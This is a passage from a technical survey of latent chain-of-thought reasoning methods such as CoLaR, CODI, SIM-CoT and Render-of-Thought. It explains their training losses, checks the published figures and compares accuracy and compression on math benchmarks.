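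Several later methods compress groups differently. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) adds a learned code for each word's position before compressing a span, so that reordering the words changes the result. *Pair-In, Pair-Out* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author as CoLaR, replaces the fixed sum with a small trained network. The network initially returns roughly a + b for the embeddings a and b. After training, it still behaves much like a sum but treats the first and second positions differently. *ReGuLaR* (2026) argues more broadly that merging grouped embeddings loses more information than using targets derived from images of the written chain, as ReGuLaR does.

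However, word order may not be the main problem at a compression factor of two. *RuPLaR* (2026) also ignores order, giving both words of a pair equal probability, yet it averages 52.3% over CoLaR's four test sets, compared with 48.8% for CoLaR. It also uses fewer latent tokens, averaging 8.1 compared with 10.0. The two methods train the model differently, so CoLaR evidently loses some accuracy for reasons other than word order.

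### Predicting a word from each group

Tan and colleagues train an adapter on Llama 3.2 1B, starting from a version already trained to write full reasoning chains. That model has never received a sum of embeddings as input. Training it only to give the right answer would in principle teach it to use these sums, but an answer of one or two tokens provides very little training signal. Tan and colleagues therefore add two more signals, one in words and one in vectors.

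The first uses the model's ordinary output head. At each latent position, the head should predict all c words of the next group, but it is built to predict only one token, so Tan and colleagues draw one word at random from the group and treat it as the correct next token. The loss is the usual one for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, averaged over the latent positions and the answer.

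Over many draws, this pushes the head towards an even split. For a group of distinct words, the expected loss is

−(1/c) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_c)

where p₁ to p_c are the probabilities of the group's words. It is lowest when each of them is 1/c. For the pair "/7", the ideal prediction gives "/" and "7" a probability of one half each. Even this perfect prediction has a loss of log c, since the model cannot know which word the program will draw. The loss is also as blind to order as the sum, because every word of the group is equally likely to be the label.

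Written chains end with a marker, so CoLaR can also use the output head's predictions at test time to detect when the latent sequence should stop. The number of latent tokens can therefore vary from problem to problem without a separate classifier like CCoT's.

### Predicting the next vector

The output head can only output words from the vocabulary, so it cannot produce a sum of embeddings. A second component, the latent head, predicts the next sum from the top-layer hidden state. It outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each entry of the vector. At test time, the program draws each entry as μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and feeds the resulting vector into the model's first layer.

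The true sums are available from the start, so training can process all the latent positions at once, unlike in Coconut. But like CCoT's generating adapter, the model is trained on correct inputs and has to use its own imperfect predictions at test time. Yerram and colleagues think the errors that accumulate as a result partly explain why direct supervision is weak on longer chains.

Tan and colleagues tested two losses for the latent head. One is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, the standard measure of how improbable the true value e is under the predicted mean and spread. For one entry, leaving out a constant, it is

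loss = (e − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

The formula printed in the paper and on Tan and colleagues' project page has 2σ in place of 2σ², so a square appears to be missing. As printed, the formula is lowest when σ is half the squared error, which has the wrong units for a standard deviation. The standard formula is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, so a model that minimizes it well will predict a large spread where its predictions are poor.

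That property has a cost. An entry with a large σ contributes little to the loss, so training does little to improve its mean. At test time the program then adds noise about as large as the model's typical error, which doubles the expected squared distance from the target. Tan and colleagues found that this loss fitted simple problems poorly, and they replaced it on the school mathematics sets with one they call soft-MSE:

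loss = average over ε of (μ + σε − e)² − α × ½ log(2πeσ²)

In the last term, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not the target. The first term is the mean squared error of the vector the program would draw. The second rewards a larger spread, by an amount that depends on α, a positive number fixed before training.

On average, the first term equals (μ − e)² + σ², and the second is −α log σ plus a constant. Unlike in the likelihood, the mean and the spread don't interact, so the loss is lowest at σ² = α/2 whatever the error is. A fully trained latent head would therefore give the same spread for every entry of every problem. The model learns the mean by ordinary squared error, and the noise has a fixed size that doesn't reflect how uncertain the prediction is.

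Neither loss avoids CCoT's problem of averaging over several possible targets, since a Gaussian has only one peak. This is especially awkward for CoLaR because it also sums the embeddings of tokens in a group. If a solution to the spoons problem could begin with either 21/7 or 5/7, the average of the embeddings of "21" and "5" would differ only in length from their sum, which CoLaR uses when a group contains both.

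In *Pair-In, Pair-Out*, Tan and colleagues themselves list the single peak as a weakness of CoLaR, and they return to predicting actual words, using merged vectors only as input. Yerram and colleagues also remove the latent head. Their model learns to predict every word in the next group, and at test time it samples as many words as the group holds and averages their embeddings. At a compression factor of two, it scored 62.1% on SVAMP, against 52.5% for CoLaR in their rerun, and it needed about 5 passes through the training data, against about 50 for CoLaR. Their model was also trained with a teacher model that is given the written chain, so removing the latent head may not explain the whole difference.

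### One model for several compression factors

Each training step draws a new value of c between 1 and 5. When c is 1, each target is the embedding of a single token, so nothing is compressed. At test time the operator states the desired value of c in the prompt, and the same trained model produces longer or shorter latent sequences. CoLaR therefore provides the adjustable speed promised in CCoT's abstract, without the retraining that CCoT needs for each setting.

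Training on a mixture of factors also seems to improve accuracy. Tan and colleagues compared the mixed model on GSM8K with models each trained on a single factor. The mixed model scored higher at every test factor except a factor of five, where the specialised model scored higher. Training at a factor of two, for example, helped the model at a factor of four.

They then trained a model on compression factors of 1, 3, 5 and 7 and tested it on 2, 4 and 6. At the unseen factors, its latent sequences had about the right lengths, and accuracy fell at a similar rate as compression increased, though from a lower level. The model can therefore interpolate between the factors it was trained on.

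Tan and colleagues report that CoLaR struggles with compression factors above the training maximum and with fractions such as 1.5. They attribute this to text coming in whole tokens, which plausibly explains the fractions but not why a model trained on groups of up to five tokens has trouble with six. That is probably because the model has never read or produced a sum of six embeddings. Training on a wider range raises the limit, as the model trained on factors up to 7 shows, but each model still has a maximum.

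The operator also has to pick one compression factor for the whole problem. Brackets and equals signs get the same share of each vector as the numbers, and an easy step gets the same compression as a hard one. In their conference slides, Tan and colleagues list adapting the factor at test time as future work.

A small experiment suggests that the extra work of compression takes place in the upper layers. Tan and colleagues ran the spoons problem at compression factors of one to five and measured how much the vectors' size changed between successive layers of the 16-layer model. At low factors most of the change came in the first few layers, while at high factors the upper layers stayed more active. They reason that a model can predict a lone bracket in its early layers, leaving most of its depth unused. This fits Hao and colleagues' point that most tokens in a chain need little planning.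 But the experiment covers only one problem, and a change in size is only a rough sign of useful computation.

### Accuracy at factors of two and five

Tan and colleagues trained CoLaR on GSM8k-Aug and tested it on four sets of school mathematics problems. Each table cell gives accuracy, then mean reasoning length.

| Test set | Written chain | CoLaR, factor 2 | CoLaR, factor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
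| GSM8K | 49.4%, 25.6 tokens | 40.1%, 12.7 tokens | 26.8%, 5.57 tokens |
| GSM-Hard | 11.9%, 34.2 tokens | 9.1%, 14.0 tokens | 5.9%, 6.53 tokens |
| SVAMP | 59.8%, 12.1 tokens | 54.9%, 6.11 tokens | 48.4%, 2.95 tokens |
| MultiArith | 93.2%, 13.7 tokens | 91.3%, 7.35 tokens | 86.4%, 3.21 tokens |
| Average | 53.6%, 21.4 tokens | 48.8%, 10.0 tokens | 41.7%, 4.57 tokens |

The last average is the one the paper prints, though the four scores above it actually average 41.9%.

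The loss of 4.8 percentage points in Tan and colleagues' abstract matches the bottom row, but the loss varies widely between test sets. At a factor of two, it is 9.3 points on GSM8K, the set closest to the training data, and 1.9 points on MultiArith.

The gap widens at a compression factor of five, where CoLaR loses 22.6 points on GSM8K, almost half of the written-chain score, but only 6.8 on MultiArith. GSM-Hard also makes the average loss in points look smaller, because its score falls by only 6 points. But that score started at 11.9%, so the model has lost half of the problems it could solve.

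Tan and colleagues don't include a model trained only on answers, so the closest lower reference point for the recovered share is iCoT. This method gradually removes the written steps from training until the model answers without any. It scored 19.8% on GSM8K and 38.2% on MultiArith. Relative to those scores, CoLaR recovers 69% of the gap on GSM8K at a compression factor of two and 24% at a factor of five. On MultiArith, it recovers 97% and 88% at the same factors. A stronger reference would lower these shares, and other groups have reported much higher scores for some of the paper's baselines.

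CoLaR's own score is easier to reproduce. Yerram and colleagues used the official code and got 41.2% on GSM8K at a compression factor of two, close to the published 40.1%. However, their written chain-of-thought baseline scored well above Tan and colleagues'.

Tan and colleagues say that CoLaR approaches the accuracy of written chains of thought without exceeding it. They report one exception, an eight-billion-parameter model that did exceed it on a set of science questions after a further stage of reinforcement learning.

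### Which parts of the method matter

Tan and colleagues also trained four variants, each with one part of the method changed.

| Variant | GSM8K, factor 2 | GSM8K, factor 5 | Average, factor 2 | Average, factor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.1% | 26.8% | 48.8% | 41.7% |
| Latent head without a spread | 39.7% | 26.7% | 48.2% | 41.3% |
| No word labels from the groups | 39.1% | 24.8% | 48.2% | 40.1% |
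| Average instead of scaled sum | 36.9% | 20.6% | 46.6% | 38.3% |
| Gaussian likelihood instead of soft-MSE | 32.3% | 20.3% | 44.8% | 37.6% |

Removing the spread makes almost no difference. This is expected from the soft-MSE formula, since the spread learned with it is only a fixed amount of noise. A random latent head is mainly useful for reinforcement learning, which needs several different attempts at the same question.

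The word labels matter less than Tan and colleagues suggest. They call dense supervision "crucial" because the average score fell without it, by 1.6 points at a compression factor of five and 0.6 at a factor of two. But the four individual scores for the variant without it at a factor of five average 40.9%, not the printed 40.1%, so the first drop is closer to one point. On GSM-Hard, the variant scored slightly higher than the full method.

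Differences this small could also result from luck in training. The paper's confidence intervals are narrow, often a few tenths of a point, but they come from five test runs of the same trained model. Tan and colleagues fixed the random seed for training, so the intervals don't show how much the score would vary if they trained the model again with a different seed.

The choice of loss has the largest effect. With the Gaussian likelihood, CoLaR loses 7.8 points on GSM8K at a compression factor of two, presumably mostly because it adds noise where its predictions are already poor. Tan and colleagues still prefer the likelihood for the harder MATH problems, arguing that these need more exploration.

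Averaging also lowers accuracy on GSM8K by 6.2 points at a compression factor of five, which seems to confirm the variance argument. But Yerram and colleagues found no difference between dividing by the group size and by its square root in their own method. *Pair-In, Pair-Out* also starts from an unscaled sum, which makes a typical pair about 1.4 times as large as a single embedding.

The latent head is the likely explanation. Before training, Tan and colleagues divide every target by the standard deviation of the embeddings, so a typical entry of a scaled sum is about 1 at any factor. An average of five embeddings would have entries of about 0.45 on the same scale. Soft-MSE pushes the noise towards one fixed size, so the noise would be more than twice as large relative to the signal. The squared errors would also be smaller at high factors, so those factors would have less influence on training.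 Yerram and colleagues' method avoids both problems because it predicts words and adds no noise to its vectors. On this reading, the square root matters because CoLaR predicts vectors directly and mixes several factors in one model, and a method that did neither could take the average instead.

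## Latent tokens trained from the answer, the written step or an image

Unlike CCoT and CoLaR, which give every latent token a vector to match, CODI sets no targets for its latent tokens. Shen and colleagues compare the model with itself only at the point just before it states the answer, and let training find whatever latent tokens produce the right state there. Later methods again supervise the latent tokens directly, using the text of the written steps or an image of the chain.

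### The state just before the answer

CODI trains one model on two tasks at once. As the teacher, the model reads the question and learns to write the chain of thought and the answer. As the student, it reads the same question, generates six latent tokens and learns to give the answer. As in Coconut, each latent token comes from the top-layer state at the previous position, but CODI first passes that state through a small two-layer network. In both tasks, the words "The answer is:" come before the answer, and training compares the teacher and the student at the colon.

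total loss = α × teacher loss + β × student loss + γ × distillation loss

The teacher and student losses are ordinary language-model losses. The distillation loss is the absolute difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at the colon, averaged over all layers. It changes only the student's side, moving it towards the teacher. Hidden states vary in size between layers, so Shen and colleagues divide each layer's states by the teacher's standard deviation, much as CCoT divides by the variance.

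They justify choosing the colon by arguing that a written chain simply adds a shift to the hidden state there. Attention computes a weighted sum over earlier positions, so the chain adds a term to that sum, and the latent tokens only have to supply the same term. The proof leaves out the softmax. In a real model, the softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so adding a chain also reduces the weight on the question.

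The ablations are better evidence. GPT-2 scored 43.7% on GSM8K with the full method, 24.5% without the distillation loss, and 19.1% when answering directly. So a model that learns to write chains does not automatically apply that skill to latent tokens. With a separate, frozen teacher, the student scored 27.1%, which rose to 42.2% when it also practised writing chains. Using one model as both teacher and student added only another 1.5 points.

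### Dropping the last written step

In the spoons problem, the last written step, 5*3=15, already contains the answer. A teacher that has read this step can copy the 15 into its hidden state at the colon without using the rest of the chain. Training the student to match that hidden state then teaches it little more than the correct answer does.

Shen and colleagues therefore remove the last step from the teacher's chain. The teacher is given 21/7=3 and must compute 5*3 itself before answering, so its state at the colon has to depend on the earlier reasoning. Keeping the last step lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%. This loss makes the similar worry about CCoT more serious, because CCoT selects its targets from the whole chain, including the last step.

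With the step removed, CODI almost matches written chains on GPT-2 (43.7% against 44.1%) and recovers 80% of the gap on Llama 3.2 1B. On each of the other three test sets, GPT-2 does slightly better with CODI than with written chains, while Llama does 2.8 to 5.6 points worse.

CODI needs written chains for training but doesn't need to be told what each latent token should do. The training signal starts at the answer and has to pass back through every later latent token to reach the first, which Shen and colleagues expect to become a bigger problem with longer latent sequences. The signal also doesn't force the model to use all six tokens. Tests that remove some of them check whether it does.

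### When latent tokens become nearly identical

Without targets of their own, latent tokens can also become nearly identical. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *SIM-CoT* by training Coconut with increasing numbers of latent tokens, two for each reasoning step. Accuracy generally improved from one pair to four, but with five pairs, training sometimes collapsed and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%.

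The average distance between latent vectors was 28.34 in a successful run with five pairs and 4.21 in a collapsed run, where the vectors had also drifted away from the word embeddings. Wei and colleagues passed the latent tokens through the output head to see which words they most resembled. In the collapsed model, these were mostly numbers, with almost no operators. In the spoons problem, that would mean keeping the 21 and the 7 but losing the instruction to divide.

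SIM-CoT prevents this by adding a second language model, called the decoder, during training. The decoder receives latent token k and has to write step k of the chain:

loss for step k = −Σ log p(next token of the step | latent token k, the step so far)

In the spoons problem, the decoder has to write 21/7=3 from the first latent token and 5*3=15 from the second. It doesn't receive the question as input, so each latent token must contain everything its step requires. Two identical latent tokens would produce the same text, so the loss penalises collapse directly. The decoder isn't used after training, so it adds nothing to the running time.

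This target is more flexible than those of CCoT and CoLaR because it allows any vector from which the decoder can write the step. It may also avoid averaging over several possible solutions. If a problem could start with either of two steps, the decoder can learn to give each some probability, whereas a squared-error loss favours a vector halfway between their targets.

The decoder has to suit the model, though. Adding a one-billion-parameter decoder to CODI on Llama 3.2 1B raised GSM8K accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, but decoders of three and eight billion parameters lowered it to about 50%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small decoder works because it starts as a copy of the model and so represents information in the same way.

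### Accuracy with step-level supervision

Wei and colleagues added the decoder to both Coconut and CODI. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) uses CODI with the decoder as its example of strong supervision and CODI without it as its example of weak supervision. The table gives Wei and colleagues' GSM8K results for these two versions of CODI.

| Model | Direct answer | Written chain | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | Recovered share, without and with SIM-CoT |
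|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1% | 42.7% | 42.0% | 42.6% | 97%, 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8% | 58.4% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 81%, 92% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3% | 71.5% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 68%, 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 71.7% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 67%, 76% |

SIM-CoT helps at every model size, but the two largest models still lose about a quarter of the benefit of writing the chain. The abstract claims that SIM-CoT closes the gap on the eight-billion-parameter model, which is too strong for GSM8K, where written chains lead by 7.6 points. The claim is more accurate for the other test sets, such as SVAMP, where that model scored 79.4% with latent tokens and 73.1% with written chains.

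Coconut gained much more than CODI, probably because it started with less supervision. Its score rose from 36.6% to 44.8% on GPT-2 and from 33.2% to 42.2% on Llama 3.2 1B. The GPT-2 result is 2.1 points above Wei and colleagues' written-chain baseline, and they present it as the first time a trained latent method has beaten written chains. The lead would be only 0.7 points over Shen and colleagues' baseline, which was 44.1% for the same model and training data.

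### Matching latent tokens to the chain more loosely

SIM-CoT assigns one written step to each latent token, so a short problem leaves the later tokens with nothing to match. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of its training problems have fewer than six steps, although the GPT-2 model always generates six latent tokens. It also reports that the last three tokens in SIM-CoT were more alike than the first three, with an average cosine similarity of 0.805 compared with 0.591, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

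CODI showed a different pattern. Its odd-numbered tokens resembled one another (0.693), as did its even-numbered ones (0.800), but the similarity between the two groups was only 0.250. Li and colleagues describe this as another form of collapse, but the tokens could also be alternating between two jobs, which would produce the same pattern. Shen and colleagues had noticed that latent tokens resembling intermediate results were separated by apparently meaningless ones, and they suggested that a calculation may take more than one pass.

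Li and colleagues' method, Prototype-Mediated Process Supervision (PMPS), keeps CODI's teacher and student and also compares the latent tokens with the teacher's hidden states along the written chain. Written tokens far outnumber latent ones, so one-to-one pairing is impossible. PMPS sorts both kinds into a shared set of learned categories, called prototypes, and matches latent tokens with written tokens in similar categories.

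Suppose there are two prototypes, and a written token belongs 90% to the first and 10% to the second. The first latent token has shares of 80% and 20%, and the second has 20% and 80%. Multiplying the matching shares and adding the products gives the written token a score of 0.74 with the first latent token and 0.26 with the second. A softmax turns these scores into weights, so the written token mainly supervises the first latent token but has some influence on the second.

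The loss then measures how well the latent tokens, combined with these weights, predict each written token's categories, and how well the written tokens predict each latent token's categories. A balancing procedure spreads the tokens evenly over the prototypes, which prevents every vector from ending up in the same category. Early in training, PMPS also favours matches between tokens at similar relative positions, so the first latent token is initially matched mostly with the beginning of the chain. This preference fades to zero by the end of training.

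The table shows Li and colleagues' own runs of each method on GSM8K.

| Model | Written chain | CODI | SIM-CoT | PMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.5% | 40.9% | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 59.8% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.0% | 53.9% | 56.0% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.3% | 54.3% | 61.4% | 63.5% |

PMPS outperforms SIM-CoT on every model, but on Llama 3.2 1B the difference is about seven problems. Its practical advantages are clearer. It adds fewer than two million parameters during training, while SIM-CoT's decoder roughly doubles the number of parameters being trained. It also works on reasoning chains that aren't divided into steps.

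That allowed Li and colleagues to train it on MATH, whose solutions have no markers between steps. Llama 3.2 3B scored 11.0% with PMPS, 8.8% with CODI and 21.0% with written chains. Qwen3 4B scored 19.6%, 17.6% and 38.6% respectively. Better supervision of the latent tokens gained about two percentage points over CODI on these harder problems, but written chains were still almost twice as accurate.

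### Wording and layout

A text target may also waste some of a latent token's capacity. In *ImgCoT*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue this about autoencoders, which compress a chain into a few vectors and learn to rebuild the original from them. If the original is text, the loss counts a harmless change of wording as an error, so the vectors must store word choice and grammar as well as the reasoning. In the paper's example, the rebuilt text is fluent but omits one of four rules and changes how two others depend on earlier ones.

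They therefore draw the chain as a picture, with a box around each step and arrows between the boxes, and train an autoencoder to rebuild the picture. The language model then learns to generate the picture's compressed form before it answers. It doesn't need the picture itself at test time.

The drawing still contains all the words, so the wording remains part of the target, but the errors that are penalized most change. Boxes and arrows take up many pixels, while a wrong digit changes only a few, so a compressed picture is likely to keep the layout and blur the text. Chen and colleagues see this blurring in the rebuilt pictures. Keeping the layout at the expense of the text suits arithmetic poorly, because a single wrong digit ruins the answer.

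The method also compresses each picture heavily, into eight codes from a list of 4,096. Each code takes 12 bits, so the whole target holds at most 96 bits, as much as 12 characters of text at 8 bits each. The reasoning chains for many school problems contain more than 12 digits.

Chen and colleagues tested the argument by replacing the pictures with text targets of the same length. In mathematics, the change made less than a point of difference. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 9.2% on GSM8K with pictures and 8.3% with text, and 9.8% and 9.0% on MATH. Both GSM8K scores were far below the 16.9% that the model achieved with written chains. The difference was larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the model scored 34.5% with pictures and 27.3% with text.

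A looser version of ImgCoT generates the eight latent tokens and then writes out the steps the model predicts least well. This raised GSM8K accuracy from 9.2% to 17.5%, slightly above that of the full written chain, but it also lengthened the reasoning from 8 to 64.7 tokens, more than half the full chain's 116.3.

### Reading the picture with a vision model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Render-of-Thought*, also use pictures, but theirs show the chain as a single line of text, without boxes or arrows. They pass the picture through the vision encoder of a model that can already read images. The encoder produces a row of vectors from left to right, and each latent token is trained to match the next vector. This preserves word order, which CoLaR's sums discard within each group.

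Training has two stages. The first keeps the language model fixed and trains only a small network that converts its hidden states into image vectors. The second keeps that network fixed and trains the language model to give the right answer. The loss in the second stage no longer compares the latent tokens to the image, so it doesn't require them to match a readable picture, although the abstract describes the resulting reasoning as explicit and traceable.

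The image stage helps. Qwen3-VL 4B scored 37.8% on GSM8K with both stages and 24.8% with only the second, which is below its 26.2% for direct answers. Written chains scored 81.2%, so the full method closed 21% of the gap between direct answers and written chains. On MultiArith, the full method scored 97.2%, close to the 98.3% for written chains.

*OneLatent* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduces the whole chain to one latent token. It prints the chain as a square image and gives it to DeepSeek-OCR, a model built to read text from images. The training target is the model's hidden state at the end of the image, a vector of 1,280 numbers. This is closer to CCoT than to ImgCoT, because the target is the state of a language model that has just read the chain. Since the image includes the entire chain, the target may contain a copied answer. CODI avoids this shortcut by dropping the last step.

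Their headline result is an 11-fold reduction in output for an average loss of 2.21 points. The average hides two opposite changes.

| Test set | Direct answer | Written chain | OneLatent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.8% | 40.5% | 24.8% |
| GSM-Hard | 1.4% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| SVAMP | 5.0% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| ProntoQA (logic) | 91.0% | 94.5% | 99.8% |
| ProsQA (logic) | 60.4% | 76.2% | 97.8% |

OneLatent loses an average of 12.6 points and more than a third of the correct answers on the three arithmetic sets, but gains 13.5 points on the two logic sets. The logic results are weak evidence for the image target, because Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 had reached 96.6% on ProsQA with fixed tokens that carried no information. Lv and colleagues don't report a version trained in the same way without the image, and describe the work as ongoing.

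### Why the number of latent tokens is usually fixed

CCoT and CoLaR decide when to stop as they go. Nearly all the methods in this section use a number set in advance.

| Method | What training needs besides questions and answers | Number of latent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CODI | written chains | fixed at 6 |
| SIM-CoT | written chains divided into steps | fixed before training |
| PMPS | written chains | fixed at 6 or 8 |
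| ImgCoT | written chains and an image autoencoder | fixed at 8; the looser version adds a variable amount of text |
| Render-of-Thought | written chains and a vision encoder | fixed at 32 for school problems and 64 for MATH |
| OneLatent | written chains and DeepSeek-OCR | fixed at 1 |

Every method needs written chains, so all of them still require collecting worked solutions. Because the length is fixed, the spoons problem gets as many latent tokens as a problem with six steps.

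Wang and colleagues let Render-of-Thought end its own reasoning, and its GSM8K score fell from 37.8% to 3.9%. Its stop signal was unreliable, and stopping early greatly lowers the score. With a fixed length of 16 tokens it scored 11.4%, and with eight only 1.9%, far worse than answering directly. Running too long lowered the score less, to 32.1% with 256 tokens.

In an example from MATH, the latent tokens became nearly identical after a certain point. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had finished reasoning and was keeping the result available for the answer. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in SIM-CoT's last tokens, where the extra tokens had no step to represent. Under either explanation, a fixed length that is enough for hard problems is likely to waste tokens on easy ones.

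### How wordy chains raise the compression factor

With a fixed number of latent tokens, the compression factor also depends on how wordy the original chains were. CODI's factor on GPT-2 is 3.1 for equations but 7.8 for sentences. Shen and colleagues found that training on sentences instead of equations lowered CODI's accuracy from 43.7% to 35.3% on GPT-2, and from 55.6% to 49.7% on Llama 3.2 1B. Written chains became less accurate too, so CODI still compared well with them. But someone choosing a method could write equations, which are shorter and more accurate than sentences, and CODI compresses those by a factor of only about three.

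How much Render-of-Thought compresses reasoning depends on the chains it is compared with. Its 32 latent tokens replace sentence chains averaging 127 tokens, a factor of four. But in Li and colleagues' tests, the smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B needed only about 43 tokens for both an equation chain and its answer. Compared with chains of that length, 32 latent tokens would save very little.

In the most extreme example, Lv and colleagues used a language model to lengthen the chains for ProsQA from about 33 tokens to 805, then trained OneLatent on the longer versions. Its output was still about ten tokens, including the answer, so the compression ratio rose from about 4 to 80.6. Accuracy barely changed, from 97.8% to 98.1%. The same procedure on ProntoQA produced the paper's highest ratio, 87.4.

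## Reinforcement learning on latent tokens

All the training described so far teaches the model to imitate a written chain in some way. If the chain for the spoons problem finds the price of one spoon first, the latent tokens learn to do that too, even if another method would work better for the model. Tan and colleagues expect imitation to limit CoLaR's accuracy to that of the chains it learns from, so they add a second stage of training that rewards the model only for its answer.

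During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts that end in a right answer more likely and the others less likely. This stage needs only questions with known answers, although CoLaR still needs written reasoning chains for its earlier supervised training.

### Why the latent tokens have to vary

Reinforcement learning requires attempts that differ, and it requires the probability of each attempt because it works by changing those probabilities. Written chains of thought meet both requirements. The model samples each word from a probability distribution, so a second attempt can differ from the first, and the probability of a whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its words.

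Coconut and CODI always produce the same latent tokens for the same question, and they assign no probability to the hidden states they feed back into the model. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) works around this with Switch-GRPO, which calculates probabilities only for the words the model writes.

CoLaR avoids the problem because its latent head samples each vector from a Gaussian, so repeated attempts differ, and the Gaussian formula gives the probability density of each sample.

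### Scoring a group of attempts

Tan and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each attempt against other attempts at the same question. CoLaR makes eight attempts per question, each with its own latent tokens and answer. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The program then calculates

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

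Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Once an attempt's probability has moved 20% in the intended direction, moving it further no longer lowers the loss, which limits how much one group can change the model.

Tan and colleagues also average each attempt's loss over its latent and answer tokens. If the model gets two of four attempts at the spoons problem right, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

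| Attempt | Tokens | Reward | Advantage | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |
| C | 10 | 1 | +1 | +0.1 |
| D | 5 | 1 | +1 | +0.2 |

C and D are both right and have the same advantage, but D has half as many tokens, so each of its tokens receives twice as much of it. This favours short correct chains. The averaging also penalises short wrong chains most heavily, which Tan and colleagues see as an incentive for the model to think longer while it is still failing.

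In this group the two pressures on length would roughly cancel, since one short attempt is right and the other is wrong. Chains should get shorter when short attempts succeed more often than long ones. In the MATH training run that Tan and colleagues plot, accuracy rose from 9% to 14% while the latent sequence grew from 40 to 60 tokens, then stayed between 14% and 16% while the length fell to 20. Short attempts may have had an advantage by then because errors build up along a latent sequence.

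When all eight attempts at a question fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Before reinforcement learning, CoLaR solved 8.9% of the MATH test problems on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5.3% on Llama 3.2 1B. If the models did no better on the training problems, all eight attempts would fail on at least 47% of questions for Qwen and 65% for Llama. This may be one reason Tan and colleagues saw a larger gain on Qwen.

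### Ten latent tokens for a MATH problem

The table gives accuracy and mean reasoning length on MATH. DeepSeek had trained the Qwen model on the output of its R1 reasoning model.

| Form of reasoning | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 23.5%, 209 tokens | 9.7%, 210 tokens |
| CoLaR before reinforcement learning | 8.9%, 56.8 tokens | 5.3%, 83.1 tokens |
| CoLaR after reinforcement learning | 14.3%, 9.8 tokens | 7.1%, 16.1 tokens |
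| The same without averaging over tokens | 13.8%, 128 tokens | 0.0%, 128 tokens |

The abstract's figures, a gain of up to 5.4% and an 82.8% reduction in length, compare CoLaR with itself before reinforcement learning. The final Qwen model's reasoning is 95% shorter than the written chain, but its accuracy is 9.2 points lower, a loss of about two fifths of the correct answers.

The last row shows that averaging over tokens caused the short chains. Without it, both models ran to the limit of 128 latent tokens, and Llama solved none of the problems.

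The final length is also hard to reconcile with what CoLaR's latent tokens are supposed to contain. Tan and colleagues ran these tests at a compression factor of two, so a chain of 209 written tokens should need about 105 latent ones. Ten vectors can't hold the whole chain at two tokens each. The model must be leaving out most of the steps, storing something other than sums of token embeddings, or working out much of the answer directly from the question. The reward permits all three because it depends only on the answer.

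A direct-answer baseline would help separate these explanations, but Tan and colleagues don't report one for MATH, so the recovered share is also unknown.

### Results with eight billion parameters

CoLaR came much closer to written chains on Llama with eight billion parameters. MATH-500 is a subset of 500 MATH problems.

| Test set | Written chain | CoLaR before reinforcement learning | CoLaR after |
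|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.5%, 93.6 tokens | 70.8%, 47.3 tokens | 71.9%, 13.3 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 54.6%, 168 tokens | 45.8%, 67.7 tokens | 52.4%, 17.6 tokens |
| GPQA | 35.7%, 216 tokens | 32.4%, 101 tokens | 37.5%, 66.7 tokens |

On MATH-500, CoLaR's final model is within 11 problems of the written chain and uses about a tenth of the tokens, which is its best result on mathematics. On GPQA, it beats the written chain by 1.8 points, but that is only a handful of questions because the benchmark has just a few hundred. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning added only about 15 correct answers out of 1,319, although it cut the reasoning length by more than two thirds.

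The written-chain model in this table was not trained with reinforcement learning. The same extra training would probably have raised its accuracy, so the table can't show how much compression itself lowers accuracy.

### A failed attempt on school problems

*Selective Latent Thinking* reports an attempt to improve CoLaR on Llama 3.2 1B with reinforcement learning, using the official code. Average accuracy fell by 0.20 points, with changes of +0.04 on GSM8K, −0.20 on GSM-Hard, −1.00 on SVAMP and +0.36 on MultiArith. The average chain length rose from 18.4 to 19.3 latent tokens.

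The starting model was weak, however. The attempt used the version of CoLaR with the Gaussian likelihood, which scored 23.3% on GSM8K before reinforcement learning, while Tan and colleagues reported 32.3%. Its chains on GSM-Hard averaged 43.6 latent tokens, compared with 16.6 in the original. Something had probably gone wrong in the supervised stage. The attempt also doesn't cover MATH, where Tan and colleagues report their largest gains.

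*Selective Latent Thinking* also states that the CoLaR paper has no reinforcement-learning results on GSM8K. This is true of the one-billion-parameter model, but Tan and colleagues report a rise in accuracy from 70.8% to 71.9% on the larger one. Both papers therefore report little or no gain in accuracy on school math problems. Reasoning length fell by 72% in the CoLaR paper but did not fall in the *Selective Latent Thinking* rerun.

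### Mixtures of word embeddings

Latent-SFT, a supervised method, gives its latent tokens a form that suits reinforcement learning better. The model calculates its usual probabilities for the next word, keeps the ten most likely words, and uses their weighted average as the latent token:

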